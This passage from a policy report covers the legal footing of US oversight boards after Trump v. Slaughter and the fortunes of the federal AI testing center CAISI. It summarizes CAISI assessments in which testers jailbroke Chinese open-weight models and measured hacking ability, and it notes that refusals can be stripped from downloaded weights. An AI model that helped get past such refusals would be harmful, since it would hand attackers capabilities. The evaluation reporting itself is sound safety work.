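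In May 2025 Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the vice chair and a Democrat, without publicly stating a cause, and Brown sued. The board kept its quorum of three because four members remained, including the chair, Jennifer Homendy, who is also a Democrat.

Four of its methods help to explain its reputation.

The National Transportation Safety Board can't employ an expert on every engine and signaling system, so it invites the manufacturer, the airline, the unions and others to join the investigation as "parties" and supply engineers who help collect facts. Lawyers and insurers can't take part, and the parties have no role in the board's analysis, although they can submit their own proposed conclusions. The danger is that companies help to investigate themselves, and the board's main defense is its power to punish a party. In June 2024, after a Boeing executive discussed details of the investigation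 into a door plug that blew off an Alaska Airlines jet, the board cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation. AI testers rely on developers' staff in a similar way but have much less power to punish a developer.

The NTSB determines the "probable cause" of an accident and leaves fines, prosecutions and compensation to others. Its final reports, like the Chemical Safety Board's, can't be used as evidence in a suit for damages, but lawyers can use the facts that investigators collect.

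In 1990 the NTSB began publishing a "Most Wanted List" of the safety improvements it considered most urgent. The 2021–2023 edition had ten, including better protection for rail workers and collision-avoidance technology on all road vehicles. The list gave journalists and lawmakers a short summary of the board's many safety recommendations.

The National Transportation Safety Board holds public hearings and votes on the findings of major investigations in public meetings. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. That summer the board spent three days publicly questioning officials from the Army and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air travel.

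### What the duty to respond adds

The history of automatic train braking is a fair test of the duty to respond, because that duty stayed in place while other things changed. In 1970, after a head-on collision in Connecticut, the NTSB recommended a system that would stop trains before they collided. The board repeated the recommendation for decades, put it on its first Most Wanted List, and received replies. In September 2008, a commuter train ran a red signal in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress passed a law requiring the system the next month, and railroads finished installing it in 2020. Lawmakers had a well-developed remedy available because of the board's long record, but it took the deaths to get them to act.

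Public attention can also make a regulator act quickly. Six weeks after the Washington collision, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations to close a helicopter route beside the airport when planes were using certain runways. The FAA, which had already restricted helicopters temporarily, made permanent changes within days. The board had found 85 very close encounters between helicopters and planes there over about three years, using data the FAA already had.

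The FAA could act that quickly because it controls the airspace, and it can order airlines to change their equipment. When it accepts a recommendation, someone else usually pays most of the cost. The Department of Energy, by contrast, owns the plants the DNFSB reviews, writes their safety rules and has to meet production targets, so any improvement the board asks for comes out of the department's own budget or schedule. Accidents at the plants are also rare and happen on closed sites, so the DNFSB's warnings seldom reach a frightened public.

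Staff size matters less than it might seem. The DNFSB has over 100 people for ten sites, which is generous compared with the Chemical Safety Board's staffing. EPA and OSHA have a similar duty to respond to the Chemical Safety Board's recommendations, but those recommendations have often stayed open for years.

The duty to respond probably helps most by creating a dated public record. Because the Secretary of Energy had to answer by set dates, the DNFSB could give Congress a list of missing answers, which the New Mexico legislators used. But the stronger form of the duty applies only to formal recommendations, and the Secretary has not had a new one to answer since January 2024. A president can prevent that form of the duty from taking effect by leaving board seats empty.

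The NTSB's 80% acceptance rate is less likely than most to be inflated by a board asking only for what people will accept. The NTSB doesn't have to weigh the costs of its proposals, so it can ask for things a regulator will refuse, whereas the DNFSB must consider whether its recommendations are technically and economically feasible. But the NTSB grades its own recommendations, as the Chemical Safety Board does, and the rate counts a small change to a checklist the same as automatic braking on the railroads. It also leaves out how long adoption took, so a recommendation that took half a century counts as a success. The same method would count the DNFSB's Recommendation 2020-1 as accepted.

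## Legal force and the president's power to dismiss

Presidents can also empty seats by dismissing members. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't restrict dismissals at an agency that writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. The justices left more room for restrictions at bodies that only investigate and report. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving a board legal force and protecting its members from dismissal. The courts haven't settled how much protection even a purely advisory board can have.

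### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and under a 1914 law the president could dismiss one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He didn't accuse them of any of these, and told them that their continued service didn't fit his administration's priorities.

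Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about the same agency and the same clause. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled that President Franklin Roosevelt had unlawfully dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner. The justices reasoned that the commission's work resembled a legislature's or a court's, so its members weren't using the president's power. Congress went on to create dozens of similar agencies.

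In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president. Because no president can run the government alone, officers use that power on the president's behalf, and the president answers to voters for what they do. Roberts concluded that a president can't be responsible for officers without the power to dismiss them.

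Roberts then listed the FTC's uses of executive power. The agency writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies in its own hearings, and sues in federal court, where it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025. He wrote that when an agency enforces a law against private parties, it exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it".

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that the Constitution contains no general rule on dismissals. She argued that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 decision for 90 years, and that the majority couldn't explain the limits of its new rule. She listed the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies that would probably lose their independence.

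The justices treated the central bank differently. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, five of them refused to let Trump remove Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, whom he accused of mortgage fraud, while her lawsuit continues. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) explains that the ruling was narrow because it rested on the government's failure to let Cook answer the accusation. But Roberts also placed the Federal Reserve in a tradition of protected central banking that goes back to the First Bank of the United States. This exception offers little to anyone designing a new board, since no safety agency has a history that goes back to the eighteenth century.

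Roberts declined to define executive power, but what he said about its limits matters most for oversight boards. He wrote that some bodies Congress creates have no executive power, and gave as an example the Boy Scouts of America, which has a charter from Congress. He cited a 1976 case, *Buckley v. Valeo*, in which the Court distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress legislate. He added that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", but may not "foist those agencies upon the President".

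### What a board gives up for legal force

| What the body does | Can Congress protect its members from dismissal? |
|---|---|
| Writes binding rules, decides cases against private parties, or sues in the government's name | Almost certainly not |
| Sets monetary policy | Yes, at least at the Federal Reserve |
| Hears cases as a specialized court, such as the Tax Court | Unsettled |
| Investigates, reports and advises | Unsettled |

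The FTC has all three powers in the first row. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) treats each as executive, so members of an agency with only one of these powers probably can't be protected from dismissal either. In its summary, *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown expects the Consumer Product Safety Commission to lose its protection too.

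So far, resembling a court hasn't protected a board's members from dismissal. In December 2025 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the president's dismissal of a member of the National Labor Relations Board and a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which mostly hears appeals from federal employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025). Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* and *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter* reported that the Supreme Court refused to take up either member's case after *Slaughter*. The refusals leave both dismissals in place, but they don't mean that the justices agree with the lower court.

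Members of the Chemical Safety Board and the National Transportation Safety Board are protected from dismissal at will, and the boards spend most of their time explaining accidents, which sounds like "investigative and informative" work. But the Chemical Safety Board can subpoena companies, and a judge forced it to write an accident-reporting rule that binds them. The transport board hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licenses. A government lawyer could use any of these powers to argue that the members must be removable at will, so a legal power that is marginal to a board's work could lead to all its members losing their protection.

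The president may be able to dismiss a board even if it has no power over companies. Congress founded the United States Institute of Peace to work on conflicts abroad, and a district judge ruled in 2025 that it wasn't part of the executive branch. The D.C. Circuit nonetheless thought Trump was likely to win his appeal over the dismissal of its board. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Likely to Prevail on Appeal of Institute of Peace Firings* quotes the judges' view that the institute did extensive work within the president's foreign affairs powers. An AI safety institute that arranges joint tests with other governments could face the same argument.

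When judges find a removal clause unconstitutional, they usually strike out only that clause, so the agency keeps its powers and the president gains control of them. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but asked whether Congress would have handed over so much power if it had known the president would control it. Anyone drafting a law for a strong US AI regulator should now assume that whoever is president will control the regulator's powers.

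### LeBlanc v. PCLOB

A lawsuit over PCLOB is the closest thing to a test case for advisory boards. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two of the three members dismissed in January 2025, sued that February. Trump had nominated both in 2018, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The courts have to decide whether Congress protected the members from removal and, if it did, whether the Constitution allows that protection.

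When Congress made the board independent in 2007, it dropped the rule that members served at the president's pleasure but did not add a removal clause. On May 21, 2025, District Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the statute implicitly protects members from dismissal at will. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes his reasoning that a president who could dismiss members freely would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee". He also found the protection constitutional and ordered the government to treat both men as members.

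The Justice Department argued on appeal that the law did not clearly protect board members from dismissal, and that Congress was unlikely to have created such protection in its 2007 rewrite (MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025)). Eleven members of Congress disagreed, telling the court that the rewrite was a deliberate effort to move the board out of the White House's control, which dismissal at will would undo (MLex's *President shouldn't be able to remove PCLOB members at will* (2025)).

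Three D.C. Circuit judges had already suspended Walton's ruling on July 1, writing in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) that Congress must use very clear language to limit dismissals. The Supreme Court has occasionally inferred a limit, but only for bodies that decide cases, and PCLOB analyzes and advises. LeBlanc and Felten objected that without them the board would have no quorum and couldn't do the work the law requires. The judges answered that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about the labor board and had let the dismissals stand for the time being.

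The judges counted the board's lack of power against its members. After *Slaughter* a year later, the same lack of power became the best argument an advisory board has. The two positions are compatible because the appeals judges were asking whether Congress had meant to protect the members, while Roberts was discussing when the Constitution allows Congress to do so. A board with the same weak powers might therefore win, unlike PCLOB, if its statute explicitly limited removal.

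It's still unclear whether PCLOB's advice is executive power. The board can't order, fine or sue anyone, it needs the Attorney General to issue a subpoena, and it reports to Congress as well as the president. This fits the description in *Buckley*. But Congress placed the board in the executive branch, the president appoints its members, and they advise agencies on policies still in development. They also answer only to the president, which is why the appeals judges classed them as principal officers, the highest rank of appointee. PCLOB looks more like an agency set up to work alongside the president than one that works for Congress. The government has the stronger case on the statute and would win on that alone, so the constitutional question would be left for a case about another board.

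In October 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold until the justices decided *Slaughter*, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported. The case was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James urged the judges to protect the board.

Even a complete court victory for Felten and LeBlanc would now achieve little. Felten's term ended in January 2025 and his holdover year ran out in January 2026, so he has no seat to return to. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but he and Beth Williams would be only two members, one short of a quorum. If Williams left in January 2027 with no replacement, LeBlanc would be the only member and would decide which staff reports to publish.

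### Two health panels

A legal trigger gives advice some force without letting the advisers issue orders. Two US health panels have had one since the Affordable Care Act of 2010.

The Preventive Services Task Force is a group of volunteer experts who grade screenings, drugs and counseling. Most insurers must fully cover whatever it grades A or B. The law calls for its members to be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure. Braidwood Management, a Texas company, objected to covering drugs that prevent HIV. It argued that because the task force's members could impose such costs, they had to be appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and they had not been.

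In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court rejected this argument six to three. It held that the members were inferior officers, meaning officials who work under a superior other than the president. The health secretary can dismiss them at will and can block a recommendation before insurers have to follow it. The task force's recommendations kept their legal force because the justices found that a cabinet secretary controlled the task force, although the law calls it "independent." Less than two weeks later, Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. postponed one of its meetings.

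The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Once the agency adopts a recommendation, most insurers must cover the vaccine. The committee's votes also determine which vaccines a federal program buys for about half of American children. The health secretary appoints the members, and in June 2025 Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 and chose new ones. That December the new committee voted to stop recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B shot at birth. Medical societies led by the American Academy of Pediatrics have challenged the overhaul in court.

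A secretary can ignore advice that has no legal effect, but when insurers' duties depend on the advice, replacing the advisers can change those duties without a new law. Experts whose advice binds nobody can be dismissed too, as the White House did with almost all members of the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board. Still, giving advice legal force gives officials more reason to replace the advisers. If a law barred the release of any AI model that an institute rated dangerous, whoever appointed the testers would have a large say over which models were released.

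### Accountability and insulation

Roberts's main argument for presidential control was that voters need to know whom to blame. If unelected commissioners make a bad decision and the president can't dismiss them, an election can't fix it. He also doubted that protected agencies are free from politics. He argued that Congress tends to gain influence over an agency the president can't control, citing a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenters. Gorsuch added that Humphrey was not a neutral expert and got his seat largely through loyalty to the Republican Party, and perhaps through his ties to lumber companies that the commission had investigated.

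Sotomayor agreed that accountability matters but thought Congress could weigh it against continuity and impartiality. Presidents already had other ways to control the FTC, such as choosing its chair and shaping its budget. She also pointed out that other safeguards depend on removal protection. A party-balance rule does little if the president can dismiss everyone from the other party. A five-member commission can also shrink to its chair alone, which is roughly what happened at the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

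The accountability argument is strongest for regulators, which make decisions that affect the public directly, and much weaker for a board that reviews the president's own agencies. PCLOB mainly produces information about surveillance that voters can't see for themselves. Voters can't blame a president for a program they don't know about, so dismissing the board's members makes the president harder to hold accountable. The D.C. Circuit judges didn't address this difference when they wrote that protecting appointees from the president cuts a link between the people and their elected leader.

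Legal protection against removal had limits even before *Slaughter*. In May 2025 Trump dismissed Alvin Brown from the transport board even though a clause protected its members from removal. Such a clause helps only if a court enforces it in time, and Felten's case shows that a lawsuit can last longer than the disputed term of office.

### What Congress can still use

The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that seem to survive the ruling. Most of them make it harder for an agency to act, which is useful for restraining a regulator but can backfire when applied to an oversight board.

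If a commission needs three members to act, the Senate can stop it from acting by refusing to confirm the president's nominees. That gives the Senate some leverage over a regulator the president wants to use. But a president who dislikes a watchdog may welcome the stoppage, and at PCLOB dismissing three members was enough to stop new projects.

On a board split three to two between the parties, a rule requiring four votes would give the smaller party a say in every decision. The president could still dismiss both of that party's members, leaving too few votes for the board to act, which would protect a regulator's targets. At an oversight board, the rule would also let the president's party block a critical report.

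Senate confirmation lets senators press for better nominees or reject weak ones, and Congress could require it for inferior officers too. But confirmation delays have left several of the boards above short of members for years.

The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedural rules for agencies. These rules suit oversight boards best because they don't depend on who sits on the board. For example, Congress could require agencies to answer recommendations or boards to publish their findings. Enforcement is the weak point, as the Department of Energy's unanswered letters showed.

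Congress can take powers back by shrinking, splitting or abolishing an agency. Gorsuch warned that a president would probably veto any such attempt, so in practice Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto.

Congress could also protect a body's director by giving another board the sole power to dismiss that person. In 2020, the head of the agency that runs Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, dismissed several network chiefs. Congress then required a majority vote of the International Broadcasting Advisory Board to remove one. The president fills most of the board's seven seats with the Senate's consent. Trump dismissed six of its members in January 2025. That summer the agency tried to move Voice of America's director, Michael Abramowitz, to a management job in North Carolina, and then to remove him when he refused.

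On November 10, 2026, three D.C. Circuit judges ruled for Abramowitz. In *Abramowitz v. Lake*, Pillard (2026) wrote that the law was consistent with the Constitution. The judges reasoned that the chain of command is intact because the president controls the board and the board controls the director. But the board has no quorum, so nobody can remove the director at present. In *Does the President's Removal Power Extend to the Voice of America?* (2026), published in Reason, the law professor Jonathan Adler asked "what good is control over a department head that is incapable of acting?" He expects the administration to seek further review, and the Supreme Court may well be less receptive to the judges' reasoning. If the ruling stands, a president who wants to remove a protected director will first have to fill the board's seats, which reverses the usual incentive to leave them empty.

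The ruling also puts the staff and directors of small bodies at risk. In *Slaughter*, the justices didn't decide whether a president can directly dismiss inferior officers or career civil servants. At oral argument, the government accepted that its reasoning extended to inferior officers and perhaps civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad". When PCLOB lacks a quorum, it depends on career staff to finish projects after members have left. If a president can also dismiss those staff at will, this arrangement offers much less protection than it seemed to in 2024.

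An independent advisory body may be safest inside Congress, since Roberts wrote that lawmakers may create agencies to help them with their own work. Such a body couldn't regulate or sue, and the executive branch would have less reason to share classified material with it. It would also depend on lawmakers' support, which the Office of Technology Assessment lost in 1995.

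## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Congress created all five of the boards above by law, but it has never done so for CAISI, an office inside NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Congress funds CAISI, but no statute sets its duties or protects its director. The administration can rename it, rewrite its mission or replace its leader without a vote in Congress, and it has done all three since June 2025.

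### Two new names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page, Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024, and it received its first $10 million in March. Its staff drafted guidelines for developers and tested new models with the companies' consent. In late 2024, the US and British institutes published joint pre-release tests of two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

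After President Trump returned to office, the institute narrowly escaped large cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team. It also had no part in that winter's AI summit in Paris. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the coming name change on May 29 but gave the wrong new name. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". He explained, as quoted by CDO Magazine, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

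The mission changed less than that quotation suggests. The center kept its testing work and its voluntary agreements with developers, but Lutnick also made it the industry's main point of contact in the government, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and to assess rival countries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors. It must also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, which is awkward for a testing body because one of its partners in the international network, the EU's AI Office, is a regulator.

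The center's name changed for the second time in the fall of 2026. Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026), which probably explains the change. By October 16, the National Security Agency was using the new abbreviation, CAISSI (NSA, 2026).

The new name is official. NIST uses it on the center's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and issued draft guidance under it on November 24. The mission on that page is essentially the 2025 one with "SI" in place of "AI". No law fixes the name, so the next administration could change it as easily as this one did.

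### What the center does

OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the center since the Biden administration. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced further testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). All of these agreements are voluntary. The center also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to help evaluate AI products before agencies use them.

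Much of the rest of its work is guidance on methods. NIST lists publications on the statistics of AI testing, monitoring models after release, and handling incidents during training and evaluation. NIST's November draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. The public can comment on the draft until February 22, 2027.

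The center's best-known products are its assessments of particular models. All the assessments on NIST's list since the center was renamed in 2025 are of Chinese models. CAISI published assessments of several DeepSeek models in September 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that summer, and GLM-5.3 that September. Most of these models have open weights, which anyone can download, so CAISI could test those models without the developers' permission.

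### One assessment in detail

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own cloud servers. To check their setup, they first reproduced scores Z.ai had published for two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They then gave the model nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science and mathematics, and compared the results with those of other models. The table shows scores in percent for five of the nine. Anthropic makes Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and OpenAI makes GPT-5.5.

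| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks from known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite software tools in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported bugs in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
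| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the US models on the science questions, which have been public for years, but fell far behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has never published. Developers can train a model on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so an unpublished test is a useful check on their claims. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, an older model.

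CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. A gap of 400 points on its scale means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. On this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

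The testers also looked at how easily someone could misuse the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. But it never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. CAISI pointed out that these results understate the danger, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

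CAISI's assessment of a Chinese model depended on American companies. To compare the models at full strength, CAISI tested the Anthropic and OpenAI models with their outer safety filters turned off. The public can't get those versions, so CAISI needed access that the companies could withdraw.

The center worked with the British institute to assess Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on July 16, planning to publish the weights later that month. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the release. In one test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best US models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers noted that the simulated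 network had no defenders, so the result applies only to small, weakly protected systems.

People outside the government have come to rely on this work. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, cites CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 alongside the researchers' own tests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warnings about a Chinese competitor, which makes a government body's separate tests more valuable to readers. Members of Congress from both parties have also cited the center's findings.

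### Two directors and a publication pause

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier that year. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced Burns the same month.

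In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website that described the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The tests continued, according to two people familiar with the center's work who spoke to Transformer, but outsiders no longer had an official account of what the companies had agreed to.

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on AI and security that invites companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order also tells the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. CAISI tests the same abilities, and some officials complained that the order gave CAISI's work to a new group.

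A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the story, which named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials. The concern was that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

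There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model attacks software could help attackers, but it doesn't justify stopping every report. The pause also drew criticism from the president's own party. In a letter on June 26, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible", arguing that its reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

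CAISI resumed publishing, at least in part. It dated its GLM-5.2 assessment July 8, but the text includes Z.ai's market value on July 17, so the center can't have released it before then. The Kimi K3 assessment followed on July 23. NIST lists three model assessments and two guidance documents from after the June order, so the Associated Press overstated the change when it reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research.

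CAISI did stop publishing one kind of finding, on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan directed it to study Chinese models for both and to publish the results where appropriate. In an August 13 letter, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, complained that these findings no longer appeared. The GLM-5.2 assessment supports his complaint, since it covers capabilities, safeguards and attempts to hijack the model but not propaganda.

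It's harder to tell what the public lost on American models, because CAISI wasn't publishing separate assessments of them in the year before the order either, and some of their scores still appear in the comparisons with Chinese models.

Fall resigned in July after three months, and officials and critics disagree about why. A department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Khanna's letter cites press reports that the White House forced out both directors. Fall had come from a job advising the deputy commerce secretary, which fits the official account, but a planned departure would normally come with a successor.

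NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but Raman was still doing both jobs in early November. For one of the boards above, a vacancy could mean that nobody had the authority to hire or to approve a report. CAISI has no such rule, and its testers kept working, but the vacancy leaves the center without someone senior whose only job is to argue for it.

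### The decision on Mythos and Fable

In the middle of these events, the government took its most drastic step against an AI model so far. That June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with added safeguards and made the more powerful Mythos 5 available to a limited group. On June 12, Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license for any export of its Mythos and Fable models. Under export law, sharing a technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

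Anthropic responded by shutting off access to both models, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reported. On June 26 Lutnick let a group of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls.

CAISI had the evidence needed for such a decision. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on its technical abilities. But Transformer concluded that the center's evaluations had little effect on the outcome. It described the decision as a contest among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and former AI adviser David Sacks. Politico, as cited by Transformer, listed seven officials who took part in the early discussions, none of them from CAISI. Fall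 held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

The official reasons for lifting the controls don't mention CAISI either. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department. The bureau had assessed diversion risk, the danger that the technology would reach people who shouldn't have it. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Lutnick's letter also relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on future releases. He kept the right to bring the controls back.

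CAISI's tests may have informed the decision indirectly, since the bureau and CAISI are in the same department and the bureau's staff needed technical information from somewhere. But no official has said so. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told a House hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law didn't require such a review (S&P Global (2026)). Nothing required the department to consult CAISI either.

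In the one case where the government blocked a frontier model, there is no public evidence that its main testing body changed the decision. The quality of the testing doesn't seem to have been the problem. Transformer reports that many people consider CAISI's technical staff, including former OpenAI alignment lead Paul Christiano, among the strongest in Washington. But the staff had no formal role in the process, and Lutnick could act without publishing their results or explaining why he disagreed with them. The Transportation Secretary, by contrast, must give written reasons for rejecting the transport board's recommendations.

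CAISI was not central to a second decision that summer either, when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials have since said the center will have a "crucial" role in the new voluntary standards for AI models.

### Closer to the White House

In November, ABC News carried the Associated Press story that revealed that CAISI reports informally to the White House, but the story doesn't identify the office involved. Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" the previous month after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). When the Associated Press asked about CAISI, the White House mentioned this group but didn't answer specific questions about the center.

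Critics see a loss of independence and worry most about findings on cybersecurity and bioweapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would fill these jobs.

The worry has some historical basis, because White House officials heavily edited the privacy board's 2007 report. However, CAISI already had little independence. In April and June, officials had removed its director and paused its reports without needing a special reporting line. The new arrangement would mainly let them get involved earlier, while staff are still choosing what to test and drafting their conclusions. Outsiders would find this influence much harder to detect than a canceled report.

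The Mythos decision supports the view that the center would have more influence if it were closer to the president. CAISI's results seem to have counted for little in June because the people who made the decision had the president's attention and the center's director didn't. If the staff had reported to a White House office then, someone involved in the decision might at least have read their findings.

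CAISI could become more useful to the president as a private adviser and, at the same time, less useful to everyone else as a source of findings they can trust. Which effect matters more depends on what the center is for. A company that wants to know whether GLM-5.3 is safe to use needs published results, and so does a legislator who wants to check whether the administration took a warning seriously. Because the arrangement is informal, a future official could end it without notice, so the gain in influence may not last.

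### Money and staff

Press reports disagree about the size of CAISI's budget because some count only the money Congress appropriates. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as the institute's first allocation in 2024. The center also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal technology. Adding half of the loan gives Transformer's figure of about $15 million for the year.

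The same difference explains why two comparisons with Britain disagree. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times as much money. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff.

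Even with the loan, CAISI has about as much money as the Chemical Safety Board or the privacy board. Neither board has to compete with AI companies for experts or pay for computing power to run large models. The loan is also temporary, so CAISI can't count on it to pay for permanent staff.

### Bills to write CAISI into law

Three proposals in Congress would establish the center in statute. The one that has advanced furthest is the AI Security and Innovation Act, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

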